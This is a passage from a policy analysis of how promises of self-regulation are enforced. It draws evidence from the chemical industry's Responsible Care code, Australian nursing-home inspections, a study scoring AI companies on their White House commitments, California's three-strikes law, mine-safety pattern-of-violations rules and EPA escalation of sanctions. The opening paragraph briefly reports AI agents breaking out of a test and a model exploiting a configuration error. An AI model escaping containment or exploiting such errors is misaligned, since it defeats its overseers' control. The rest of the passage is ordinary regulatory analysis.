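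The two versions also differ on how to handle a repeated breach. OpenAI's containment failed in July, when agents broke out of a test, and again in September, when a model exploited a configuration error. Under a fixed threshold, these might count as two strikes. A persuader with a sanction in reserve would first ask whether OpenAI had carried out the repairs it announced in August and whether those repairs should have prevented the September error. If the company had neglected them, Hawkins's officers would probably have considered prosecuting, whereas a persuader without a sanction could only ask for better repairs.

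## Whether promises hold without a sanction behind them

For more than a decade, the American chemical industry relied on persuasion rather than sanctions to get companies to keep their promises about safety and pollution. Factories had to report their toxic emissions by law, so outsiders could check whether the promises changed anything.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the worst company's accidents hurt every company's reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to follow.

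The code set out more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much, and in principle using less office paper was enough. Like an AI safety framework, the code held each company to targets it had set itself. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

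King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' emissions, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The 130 firms that were members in 1990 were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger. They divided the amount released by the amount that triggers emergency action under federal law:

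weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger emergency action)

King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical emitted by its trigger quantity, so ten pounds of arsenic, with a trigger of one pound, count as 10, and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, with a trigger of 5,000, count as 1. They then estimated each plant's normal emissions for that year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A plant could therefore improve its score only by cleaning up faster than its peers.

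Companies that were dirty for their branch of the industry were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. King and Lenox called this finding "weakly supported" because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. That stricter method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

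A second test, on total weighted emissions before and after 1990, gave a firmer result. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the code began, while members' rose by about 2, and the difference remained significant under the stricter method. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also say that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but defenders of the code cannot claim this as a success because companies outside it did at least as well as members.

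King and Lenox's explanation is that membership worked as a smokescreen. After an accident, a member could point to the code as proof that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell members that had changed from those that had only signed.

The code may have done more for safety than for pollution. From 1988 to 2001, members' plants had an estimated 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than comparable plants, depending on the estimation method. Companies had more reason of their own to keep the safety promises, because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

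### Adding outside auditors

The industry responded to this research. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the trade association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and designed a system to discipline and help companies that fell short. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

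Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification affected emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme, correcting for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method to study accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

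King had been more hopeful, citing his own later work, which found that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But he published that work in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it offers little evidence of what certification achieved. The trade body, now the American Chemistry Council, still reports progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) states that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without figures for non-members, it is unclear how much of that cut is due to the programme.

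The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that a plant could pass its audit without polluting less. In a 2013 draft of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. The White House Accord could have the same problem if its outside auditors confirm only that a developer has internal controls, without testing whether those controls work.

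### Inspection and explicit threats

Other American companies have made their promises under a regulator's supervision. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had committed to police themselves followed through with better compliance.

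Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because regulators can watch a company without threatening it. Close inspection of a whole industry makes broken promises more likely to come to light and assures each company that its rivals are bearing the same costs. A company that is threatened individually may make a promise only so that the threat goes away.

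Short and Toffel think some enforcement tools strengthen a company's own sense of obligation and others undermine it. Selection could also explain part of the result, because a company that volunteers without pressure may have meant to improve anyway. Either way, a regulator that wants sincere promises would do better to inspect every company from the start than to threaten individual companies until they promise something.

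Short and Toffel's other main finding is that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Persuasion therefore seems to work least well on companies that repeatedly breach their commitments, where a regulator would most want an alternative to punishment. Kagan and Scholz would probably say that many of these companies lacked the competence to comply, and the finding does not rule that out. But a new promise does not make a company safer if the company cannot keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

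### Nursing homes in Australia

If inspection matters, it may be because managers fear the penalty that could follow or because they dislike being caught. John Braithwaite, who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, and his colleague Toni Makkai tried to separate these motives. In the 1980s journalists exposed Australian nursing homes that left residents in wet sheets for hours, and in 1987 the federal government introduced 31 standards of care.

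Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), interviewed the chief executives of 410 nursing homes and compared their answers with two measures of compliance, the executives' own reports and the official record. The homes had about 40 employees on average, and the director of nursing ran almost everything, so the person whose fear of sanctions they measured could usually act on it.

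They asked each director to imagine that the home kept failing six standards. How likely was the government to find out? If the home had not fixed the problems within a year, how likely was each possible sanction, and how bad would it be? The federal government had only three sanctions, which were to stop funding new residents, to withhold the annual funding increase, or to cut off all funding. State governments could also prosecute. The basic model was

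compliance = a + b × (D × P × S, added up over all sanctions)

where D is the perceived chance of detection, P is the perceived chance of the sanction after detection, S is its perceived severity, and a and b are numbers estimated from the data. D × P × S is the expected penalty as the manager sees it.

The expected penalty did not explain compliance. The perceived chance of detection predicted compliance to some extent on both measures, but neither the chance nor the severity of punishment did. Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for groups that might respond more strongly to penalties. They found no stronger response among owners, for-profit nursing homes, unemotional managers, managers with little belief in the law, or homes that could comply cheaply.

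Some directors admitted that they were guessing at the probabilities, which makes a real effect harder to find. The study also compares managers with different beliefs about the same set of sanctions, so it does not show how the homes would have behaved without sanctions. Still, it weakens the idea that a regulator can improve compliance just by raising the fine. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, used inspections of the homes between 1988 and 1990 to test the model over time, and again found partial support for the idea that the chance of detection affects compliance.

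The inspectors' manner also mattered. Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) sorted inspection teams by their attitude to nursing homes that broke the rules. Some teams favoured reintegrative shaming, which means disapproving openly of the breach while treating the offender with respect, as someone who can put things right. Others were tolerant and understanding, and a third group treated offenders as bad people.

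Compliance improved significantly after visits from the respectful but disapproving teams and fell by about as much after visits from the stigmatising teams. Homes with tolerant inspectors came in between. The teams may have differed in ways other than attitude, but the result suggests that persuaders who avoid criticism to keep the relationship friendly get less compliance than they could. According to a summary of the study on restorativejustice.org, the respectful approach helped more when the home and its inspectors depended on each other, and shaming had no effect when they did not. Inspectors who return year after year might therefore persuade where a distant official would fail.

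### How AI companies scored

The evidence is thinner for AI developers, because no public register records how well they guard or test their models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used what the companies had published to score the fifteen that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

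The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the commitments' own wording, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

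The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 100% |
| Help people to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
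| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with the government | 13% |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Companies did best on the promise that also serves as advertising. Their second-highest score overstates their compliance, because half the companies made no audio or image models and most of these earned the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. On model weights, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three requirements, so the average could be at most 21%.

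These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also scored some items generously. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

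Nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing, and this is the larger gap in the evidence. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the highest scores may be weak evidence that promises change what companies do.

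### What persuasion needs

Persuasion has worked better in combination with other measures. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Combinations consistently reduced offending by companies. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced it, and not in every analysis. They liken such a mix to the strategy Braithwaite recommends, in which persuasion and punishment support each other.

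This result calls for some caution. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a low confidence rating. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the review as diligent but acknowledged the limits of the studies behind it, even though he had reason to like its conclusion. A pooled estimate for "combinations" also cannot show which combination a regulator should use.

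After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report the political scientist Joseph Rees's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies and little competition, which made cooperation easier. It also had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Peers did most of the persuading, but plants that ignored them knew the institute might report them to the commission.

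King and Lenox draw on the contrast with chemicals to suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who are independent of the industry and can see how each company is doing and ensure that sanctions follow. They could do their study only because a law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

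## What three-strikes laws show about counting offences

If broken promises matter only when someone ensures that sanctions follow, the simplest safeguard is to count offences and impose a fixed penalty once they reach a given number. California began doing this with repeat criminals in 1994. The nearest equivalent for companies is a 1977 federal law on mine safety.

### California's law

California adopted its Three Strikes law during an election campaign, after a parolee murdered the daughter of the man who proposed it. A strike was a conviction for a felony on the state's lists of serious or violent crimes, such as robbery. For any new felony, a person with one strike received double the usual sentence, and a person with two received 25 years to life or three times the usual sentence, whichever was longer. Most prisoners could leave on parole after half their sentence, but people with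 strikes had to serve 80%. Strikes never expired.

The third felony did not have to be a strike, so a minor drug or property crime could bring a life sentence. In 2012 voters approved Proposition 36, which ended life sentences for most people whose third felony was neither serious nor violent and let prisoners already serving such sentences apply for shorter ones. California Policy Lab's *Three Strikes Resentencing under Prop 36* (2025) reports that 2,217 people left prison earlier as a result.

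A fixed threshold is supposed to make punishment uniform, but under California's three-strikes law much of the discretion moved to the question of what to count. Prosecutors chose the charges, and judges had some say over which strikes counted. San Francisco and Kern County have similar populations and numbers of felonies, yet in the law's first sixteen years San Francisco sent 43 people to prison on a third strike and Kern sent 412, according to *Why Three Strikes Fails*, a report by CJCJ, an advocacy group that opposes the law. Three-quarters of those San Francisco imprisoned were violent offenders, against fewer than half in Kern. *Symbol and Substance*, a study of felony sentencing, notes that the law added only about a third as many prisoners statewide as forecasters had projected.

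### Whether the law deterred crime

Crime in California fell after the state passed its three-strikes law in 1994, but it was already falling, and it also fell in states without such laws. *Crime and Punishment in California* (Zimring, Kamin and Hawkins, 1999) compared arrests before and after the law in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco and found little deterrent effect. Critics replied that the study's statistics were too weak to rule one out.

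Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people with two strikes to people whom the state had tried twice for strikeable crimes but convicted once of a lesser offence. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, such as the quality of a witness or the mood of a prosecutor, so the two groups should have been alike except for the threat of a third strike. Those with two strikes had 17 to 20% fewer felony arrests. The gap also appeared in Texas, which has a similar law, but not in Illinois or New York, which have no such law.

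This is the best evidence that the threat worked, but a later reanalysis of the same data weakened it. The groups differed slightly, as the Californians with two strikes had averaged 7.6 earlier arrests and the others 8.5. Almost all of the difference in later arrests came from drug offences, for which people with two strikes had 31% fewer arrests. For the major violent and property crimes combined, the difference was 0.3%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

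Even if the original result is right, the law is an expensive way to prevent crime. A third strike raised the likely time in prison from about 5 years to about 22. If that increase cut offending by 15%, as estimated for California alone, each 10% added to a sentence cut offending by about 1.2%. A similar calculation suggests that spending 10% more on police cuts crime by about 3.5%, and the benefit is not limited to people with two strikes. A rough estimate for 2010 puts the cost of the law's extra prison time at $300 million a year, which could have paid for enough policing to prevent about 19,000 crimes.

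The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose people with two strikes commit 5% of a city's felonies. If the threat of a third strike cut their offending by 17%, the city's felonies would fall by less than 1%, a change too small to detect in its arrest figures.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, reported a larger effect and two serious drawbacks. People facing a second strike were 20% less likely to offend, and those facing a third were 28% less likely. But people who did offend while facing a third strike were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime, and some offenders moved to neighbouring states with milder laws.

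Iyengar's study appears to rest on a misreading of the law. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, but Iyengar assumed that any felony counts once a person has a first strike. The study compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, treating a burglary followed by a theft as two strikes and a theft followed by a burglary as one. Both people actually have one strike and face the same sentence next time. The study's estimates therefore deserve little weight, though the shift to worse crimes could still be real.

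### More homicides

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for that shift in homicide figures. Comparing states over time, they found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10 to 12% more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29% more in the long run, in almost all of the 24 states that had them. They suggest that a few criminals who feared a very long sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid capture.

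*"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, by Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, compared 188 cities between 1980 and 2000 and also found higher homicide rates where three-strikes laws were in force. According to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*, their earlier work on the same question found homicide rates 13 to 14% higher in the short run and 16 to 24% higher in the long run.

These estimates look too large. California's law produced nine times as many mandatory prison sentences as the laws of the other 25 three-strikes states and the federal government combined, according to Zimring and colleagues. In most states, then, an offender had little reason to fear a third strike, let alone to kill because of it. Marvell and Moody themselves expected little extra deterrence, because the laws covered few crimes and most states already had harsher sentences for habitual offenders.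 A threat too weak to prevent robberies seems unlikely to have caused thousands of murders. The states also passed their laws within a few years of one another, shortly before homicide fell steeply in places such as New York that had no such law. Anything else that slowed the decline in the three-strikes states would look like an effect of the laws.

### Marginal deterrence

The logic behind the effect is sound, whatever its size. Marginal deterrence is the incentive not to commit a worse offence, and it disappears when lesser and greater offences carry the same penalty. Iyengar's title comes from a proverb about a time when stealing a lamb or a sheep could mean hanging, so a thief might as well take the sheep.

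Suppose a robber has a 50% chance of conviction if the victim lives and a 30% chance if the victim dies. Robbery normally costs 5 years and murder 25. Killing the victim then raises the robber's expected sentence from 2.5 years to 7.5. If the robber already has two strikes, the robbery alone costs 25 years, and killing the victim lowers the expected sentence from 12.5 years to 7.5. (The numbers are invented.)

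More generally, an offender who cares only about gains and penalties will prefer the larger of two offences if

G₂ − G₁ > p₂F₂ − p₁F₁

where G is the gain from each offence, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty. If the penalties are equal and the larger offence is no easier to detect, the right-hand side is zero or less, and any extra gain is enough.

A company with two strikes would face the same choice. Suppose a third breach of any kind closes a plant at a cost of $50 million, and the regulator catches one breach in five. The expected penalty is then $10 million. The company would file a report on time if filing late saved only $1 million, but it would switch off a safety system if that saved $12 million. The rule therefore deters the harmless breach but not the dangerous one. Penalties of $10 million for the late report and $100 million for switching off the safety system would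 deter both.

A severe final strike also strengthens the incentive to hide breaches that supporters of persuasion worry about. If C is the extra penalty for concealment, a company saves money by reporting only if

C > F × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the final strike carries a $50 million fine and a concealed breach has a 20% chance of being found, the added penalty for concealment has to exceed $200 million to make hiding a breach more expensive, on average, than disclosing it. The harsher the final strike, the more a legislature has to punish concealment or invest in finding breaches itself.

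### The rule for mines

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can put a mine on notice for a "pattern of violations" that are reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. After that, every further violation of this kind brings an order to withdraw miners from the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. The notice ends when inspectors check the whole mine and find no such violations, or when they find none for 90 days.

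This is a better design than a flat third strike because paperwork faults do not close anything, and a hazard that affects more of the mine closes more of it. Congress fixed the consequence but left the regulator to decide how many violations make a pattern, and the regulator did not sanction any mine in this way for more than thirty years.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010) explains why. MSHA took nearly 13 years to write its rule, finishing in 1990, and added two limits that were not in the Act. It would count only final citations and orders, which the operator could no longer contest, and it would warn a mine before putting it on notice. Some commenters had predicted that operators would challenge every serious citation to keep it out of the count. By the early 2010s operators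 were contesting about 59,000 violations, according to Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers.

For almost 17 years, district offices of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) screened mines by their own methods and put none on notice. After three fatal accidents in 2006, MSHA built a computer model to find the worst mines and ran it five times.

| Stage, 2007–2009 | Mines |
|---|---|
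| Met the model's criteria | 89 |
| Received a warning letter | 68 |
| District manager recommended a notice | 9 |
| Received a notice | 1 |
| Faced withdrawal orders under it | 0 |

Ten of the 21 mines that escaped a warning did so because managers had capped the number of mines each office could select, as MSHA thought it lacked the staff to watch more. A warned mine could avoid a notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average for similar mines. Submitting a written improvement plan gave it extra time, whether the plan was one page or more than eighty, and MSHA did not check that operators carried the plans out.

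MSHA managers recommended a notice for nine mines. Three avoided one because the department's lawyers, expecting a challenge, had some violations downgraded from serious. Two others avoided one because the independent commission that hears operators' appeals changed their citations. The commission also changed the citations of the only mine that received a notice, so MSHA never enforced it. As in California, officials who did not want the automatic consequence, or doubted they could defend it, could avoid it by changing the count.

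### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A week later the Mine Safety and Health Administration found that its computer program had wrongly left the mine off the warning list the previous autumn. The program did not count final orders that an operator had neither paid nor contested, and Upper Big Branch had eight of them.

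The error may not have changed the outcome. The Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) notes that the mine cut its serious violations by nearly 65% between October and December 2009, so it would have passed the 30% test and would not have been on notice when it exploded. The department had an interest in playing down its mistake, but its arithmetic is correct. It also makes the rule look worse, because a mine with one of the worst records in the country could have avoided notice with three better months.

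The program also had three other faults. When the inspector general's staff corrected them and ran both versions on the same data, the original listed 17 mines and the corrected one listed 21, including five coal mines that were not on the original list. An automatic rule depends on its counting software as much as a discretionary rule depends on its officials, and operators and the public had been relying on criteria that did not match the code.

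### What changed when MSHA used the power

MSHA revised its screening in 2010 and put the first two mines on full notice in 2011. Its rule *Pattern of Violations* (2013) ended the warning step and let the agency count violations that operators were still contesting. The Department of Labor's 2014 announcement, *MSHA chief*, reported that seven mines had been on notice since the reforms. The same screening criteria identified 51 mines in 2010 and 12 in 2014.

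Mines that went through the process had 62% fewer serious violations afterwards, and their operators reported 48% fewer injuries that led to lost working time. Claims Journal (2016) gives later reductions of 66% and 55%, and by then only one mine met the criteria for review.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. MSHA selected these mines because their records were unusually bad, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. It compared each mine with its own past, not with similar mines it had left alone. Conditions were also improving more widely. Among the 200 mines with the most serious violations in each screening, many of which were never warned, the number of those violations fell by 30% between 2010 and 2014. MSHA believes the threat influenced mines that feared being next, but its other inspections may also explain the fall. The Washington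 Examiner's *APNewsBreak* reported that the National Mining Association credits the industry's own safety programme.

Mines were also closing. Between 2010 and 2013, the number of underground coal mines fell from 161 to 82 in eastern Kentucky and from 133 to 107 in West Virginia, according to Claims Journal (2014). The number of coal mines that met the screening criteria fell by a much larger share, from 42 to 6, so closures cannot explain all of the drop unless the worst mines were far more likely to close than the others.

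A different rule provides better evidence that mine operators respond to penalties. A 2006 law created a category of "flagrant" violation with fines of up to $220,000. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) followed coal mines before and after they received a flagrant violation and found that injuries fell by 20% and output per miner fell by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times what the mines saved from fewer injuries. This loss supports the operators' complaint about cost and suggests that they changed how they worked, not just how they kept records.

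In August 2011 MSHA warned two West Virginia mines formerly owned by Massey after an audit found that they had misreported or failed to report 24 injuries, which led to 1,125 lost working days. Neither mine had received a warning in the previous screening, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice*. The audit does not prove that the mines hid the injuries to stay below the threshold, but MSHA would not have found these errors by counting only what operators sent it.

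MSHA now seldom uses its power to issue pattern of violations notices. In 2024 one mine in West Virginia met the criteria, but the Department of Labor announced that MSHA had weighed mitigating circumstances and issued no notice. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026) reports that none of the country's 12,000 mines met the criteria in the year to September 2026, and that no mine had received a notice for three years. Operators can check their standing with an online calculator, which helps honest managers but also shows dishonest ones how much further they can go before meeting the criteria.

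The favourable explanation is that mines are safer. Their injury rate fell to a record low of 1.74 per 200,000 hours worked in 2025 (Aggregates and Mining Today, *Miner Injury Rate Falls to All-time Low, MSHA Says*, 2026). But operators report those injuries, and outsiders have less data to check the reports against. In January, MSHA stopped publishing data on its targeted inspections of repeat violators (DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey, *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data*, 2026). Its budget request for 2026 also proposed cutting staff from 1,697 positions in 2024 to 1,590.

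### What carries over to companies

Much of the case for and against three-strikes laws depends on the effects of imprisonment. A prisoner cannot rob anyone outside, so a long sentence prevents some crime even if it deters nobody. The closest equivalent for a company is a closure or a ban. For example, withdrawing miners from a dangerous tunnel protects them whether or not the operator becomes more careful.

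The strongest objection to long prison sentences is that most people commit fewer crimes as they get older. The Californians with two strikes in Helland and Tabarrok's data were 33 on average, so a third strike would have kept a typical one in prison until at least 53, well after many would have stopped offending. This objection does not apply to companies, which do not grow out of misconduct with age. Because new management may end a company's misconduct, there is reason to let its strikes expire after some years of good conduct, but not after three months.

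Many crimes are committed by people who are drunk, addicted or desperate and do not think about sentences. A company with lawyers and a compliance budget is more likely to know the rule and its own position under it, so a threat that barely affected Californian offenders might deter it. The company would also be quicker to find a larger offence that carries no greater penalty than a small one. But managers do not act purely on calculation either, as the Australian nursing homes showed, so they cannot be expected to follow the formulas closely.

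Killing witnesses has no ordinary corporate counterpart, but companies can also keep their count of offences down by contesting every citation and underreporting injuries. They can move a risky activity to another jurisdiction, just as offenders move to milder states if Iyengar was right.

Companies can also escape their record through a sale, whereas a conviction follows a person for life. One of the nine mines recommended for a notice avoided it because a new owner asked for time to make improvements, which may have been fair. MSHA's software had the opposite fault and could count the previous owner's violations against a new owner. A legislature that wants to count corporate offences has to decide whether the record belongs to the site, the subsidiary or the parent company, and what happens to it in a sale.

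## Whether escalation reduces repeat violations: evidence from environmental regulation

The mine safety agency used its strongest power on so few mines that the effect is hard to measure. Researchers have far more evidence from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which escalates sanctions against air polluters under the Clean Air Act and publishes each plant's history of inspections, violations and fines.

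### How the EPA escalates against air polluters

State and regional agencies do most of the enforcement, under federal guidance. Every plant can expect regular inspections. If an inspector finds a violation, or the plant reports one itself, the plant becomes a "violator" and is inspected more often, which may turn up further violations. It returns to ordinary treatment only when it has resolved all its violations.

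The next step up is "high priority violator" status, which the EPA uses for especially serious or repeated violations. High priority violations are a subset of those that state and local agencies must report, and they bring extra reporting and federal oversight (EPA, 2014). A plant with this status faces more inspections, higher fines and a deadline for fixing its problems. The regulator also has deadlines, which California's water boards lacked when their backlog of mandatory penalties built up.

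Regulators classify a plant as a high priority violator partly by rule and partly by judgment. Between 2007 and 2013 a plant qualified by meeting any one of fifteen criteria. Some were clear-cut, such as building without a required permit. Others required judging whether a reporting failure was "substantial", or whether the plant was a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". The exit requirement was stricter than the one for mines, which could escape a notice by cutting serious violations by 30%. A high priority violator had to resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have qualified it for the status.

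In 2011, after a period of low-level violations at a large Texas oil refinery, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a minor release much like its earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. More releases and fines followed until the refinery made two separate investments in pollution control and monitoring. It returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

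Publicity added to the pressure. The EPA kept an internal "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained the list through freedom of information requests and published it, and the plants on it seem to have attracted attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

### Measuring how plants respond

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used EPA records to estimate this system's effects. They followed 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries, quarter by quarter, from 2007 to 2013. About 88% of the plants complied throughout, 7% were violators at some point but never high priority violators, and 4% were high priority violators for at least one quarter.

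| Per plant, per quarter | In compliance | Violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Average fine, counting quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

Some of the rise in fines reflects worse violations rather than harsher treatment of the same ones. The last row also needs care, because the EPA does not record investments. Blundell and colleagues inferred them mainly from entries showing that regulators had confirmed a repair. They checked this method against Texas's own list of pollution-control equipment. Among plants that appeared in both sets of records, 45% of the inferred investments had a matching new device within a year. That match is reasonable but far from perfect, given that both databases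 are patchy.

Investment usually moved plants out of high priority violator status. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to compliance, 26% became ordinary violators and 25% remained high priority violators. None of those that had not invested left the status, but this is partly because the researchers assumed that any plant leaving it must have invested.

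Next they built a model of a plant deciding each quarter whether to pay for a repair. In the model, regulation costs a plant

cost per quarter = a × inspections + b × new violations + c × fines + d (if the plant is a high priority violator)

The plant invests if the repair costs less than the regulation it expects to avoid, discounted for time. Repair costs vary somewhat at random. The researchers couldn't observe a, b, c, d or the cost of a repair directly, so they looked for values that would make plants in the model invest when and where real ones did. It helped that fines and inspections rose more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, so plants with similar violations could expect different penalties and scrutiny.

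The estimates also allow costs to differ across plants. For the largest group, about 44% of plants, a repair was as costly as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as costly as a $37,400 fine, and each quarter as a high priority violator as costly as a $5,600 fine, on top of any actual fines. Inspections can be expensive because a plant may have to stop a production line. These estimates, combined with the average rates in the table, put the total cost of high priority status at roughly $28,000 a quarter for this group. Fines account for less than a third of that, and extra inspections were a heavier sanction than extra fines.

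Another group, about 17% of plants, could make repairs at a cost equivalent to a $218,300 fine and disliked high priority status much more. The estimates also imply that this group benefits from inspections, which is hard to believe of most factories but fits some evidence from India.

### A simulated world without escalation

The finding people usually cite comes from a simulation in which Blundell and colleagues gave their model a new set of fines and calculated how plants would respond over the long run. In the main version, ordinary and high priority violators of the same type paid the same fine, high priority status carried no cost of its own, and the EPA collected as much in total fines as before.

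| Simulated policy | Average fine | High priority violators | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | 1.4% | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines, same total fines | $320 | 30.8% | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines, same pollution damage | $1,980 | 2.8% | $1.53 million |
| High priority fines doubled | $360 | 1.0% | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage from pollution | $55,240 | 1.7% | $1.32 million |

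(Fines and damage are averages per plant per quarter, across all plants.)

Pollution damage rises by 164% when equal fines replace escalating ones and total fines stay the same. To keep damage at its old level with equal fines, the EPA would have to collect 519% more.

The result depends heavily on total fines staying fixed. In the simulation with existing escalation, about 5% of plants are in violation, so an average of $320 across all plants comes to about $6,500 per violator. With equal fines, a third of plants end up in violation and share the same total, so each pays less than $1,000. As more plants leave violations unrepaired, the fine per violator falls and each has less reason to repair. This would not happen if the regulator could impose unlimited total fines. The EPA probably cannot, because fines take work to impose and defend, and it would lose political support if it drove plants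 out of business over small infractions.

A smaller example, with invented numbers but the same logic as the researchers' own simplified case, shows how escalation reduces fines. A plant has one violation. A repair costs $100,000 and works 80% of the time, and there is a 10% chance of a new violation next quarter. If the regulator charges a flat fine for each unresolved violation every quarter, the fine has to be $125,000 to make the repair worthwhile, since 0.8 × $125,000 = $100,000. The plant still pays $125,000 this quarter, before the repair can take effect, and an average of 0.3 × $125,000 = $37,500 next quarter. If the regulator instead fines only plants that had a violation and didn't try to fix it, a fine of $100,000 is enough, and no plant has to pay it. This works only if the regulator can tell whether a plant tried.

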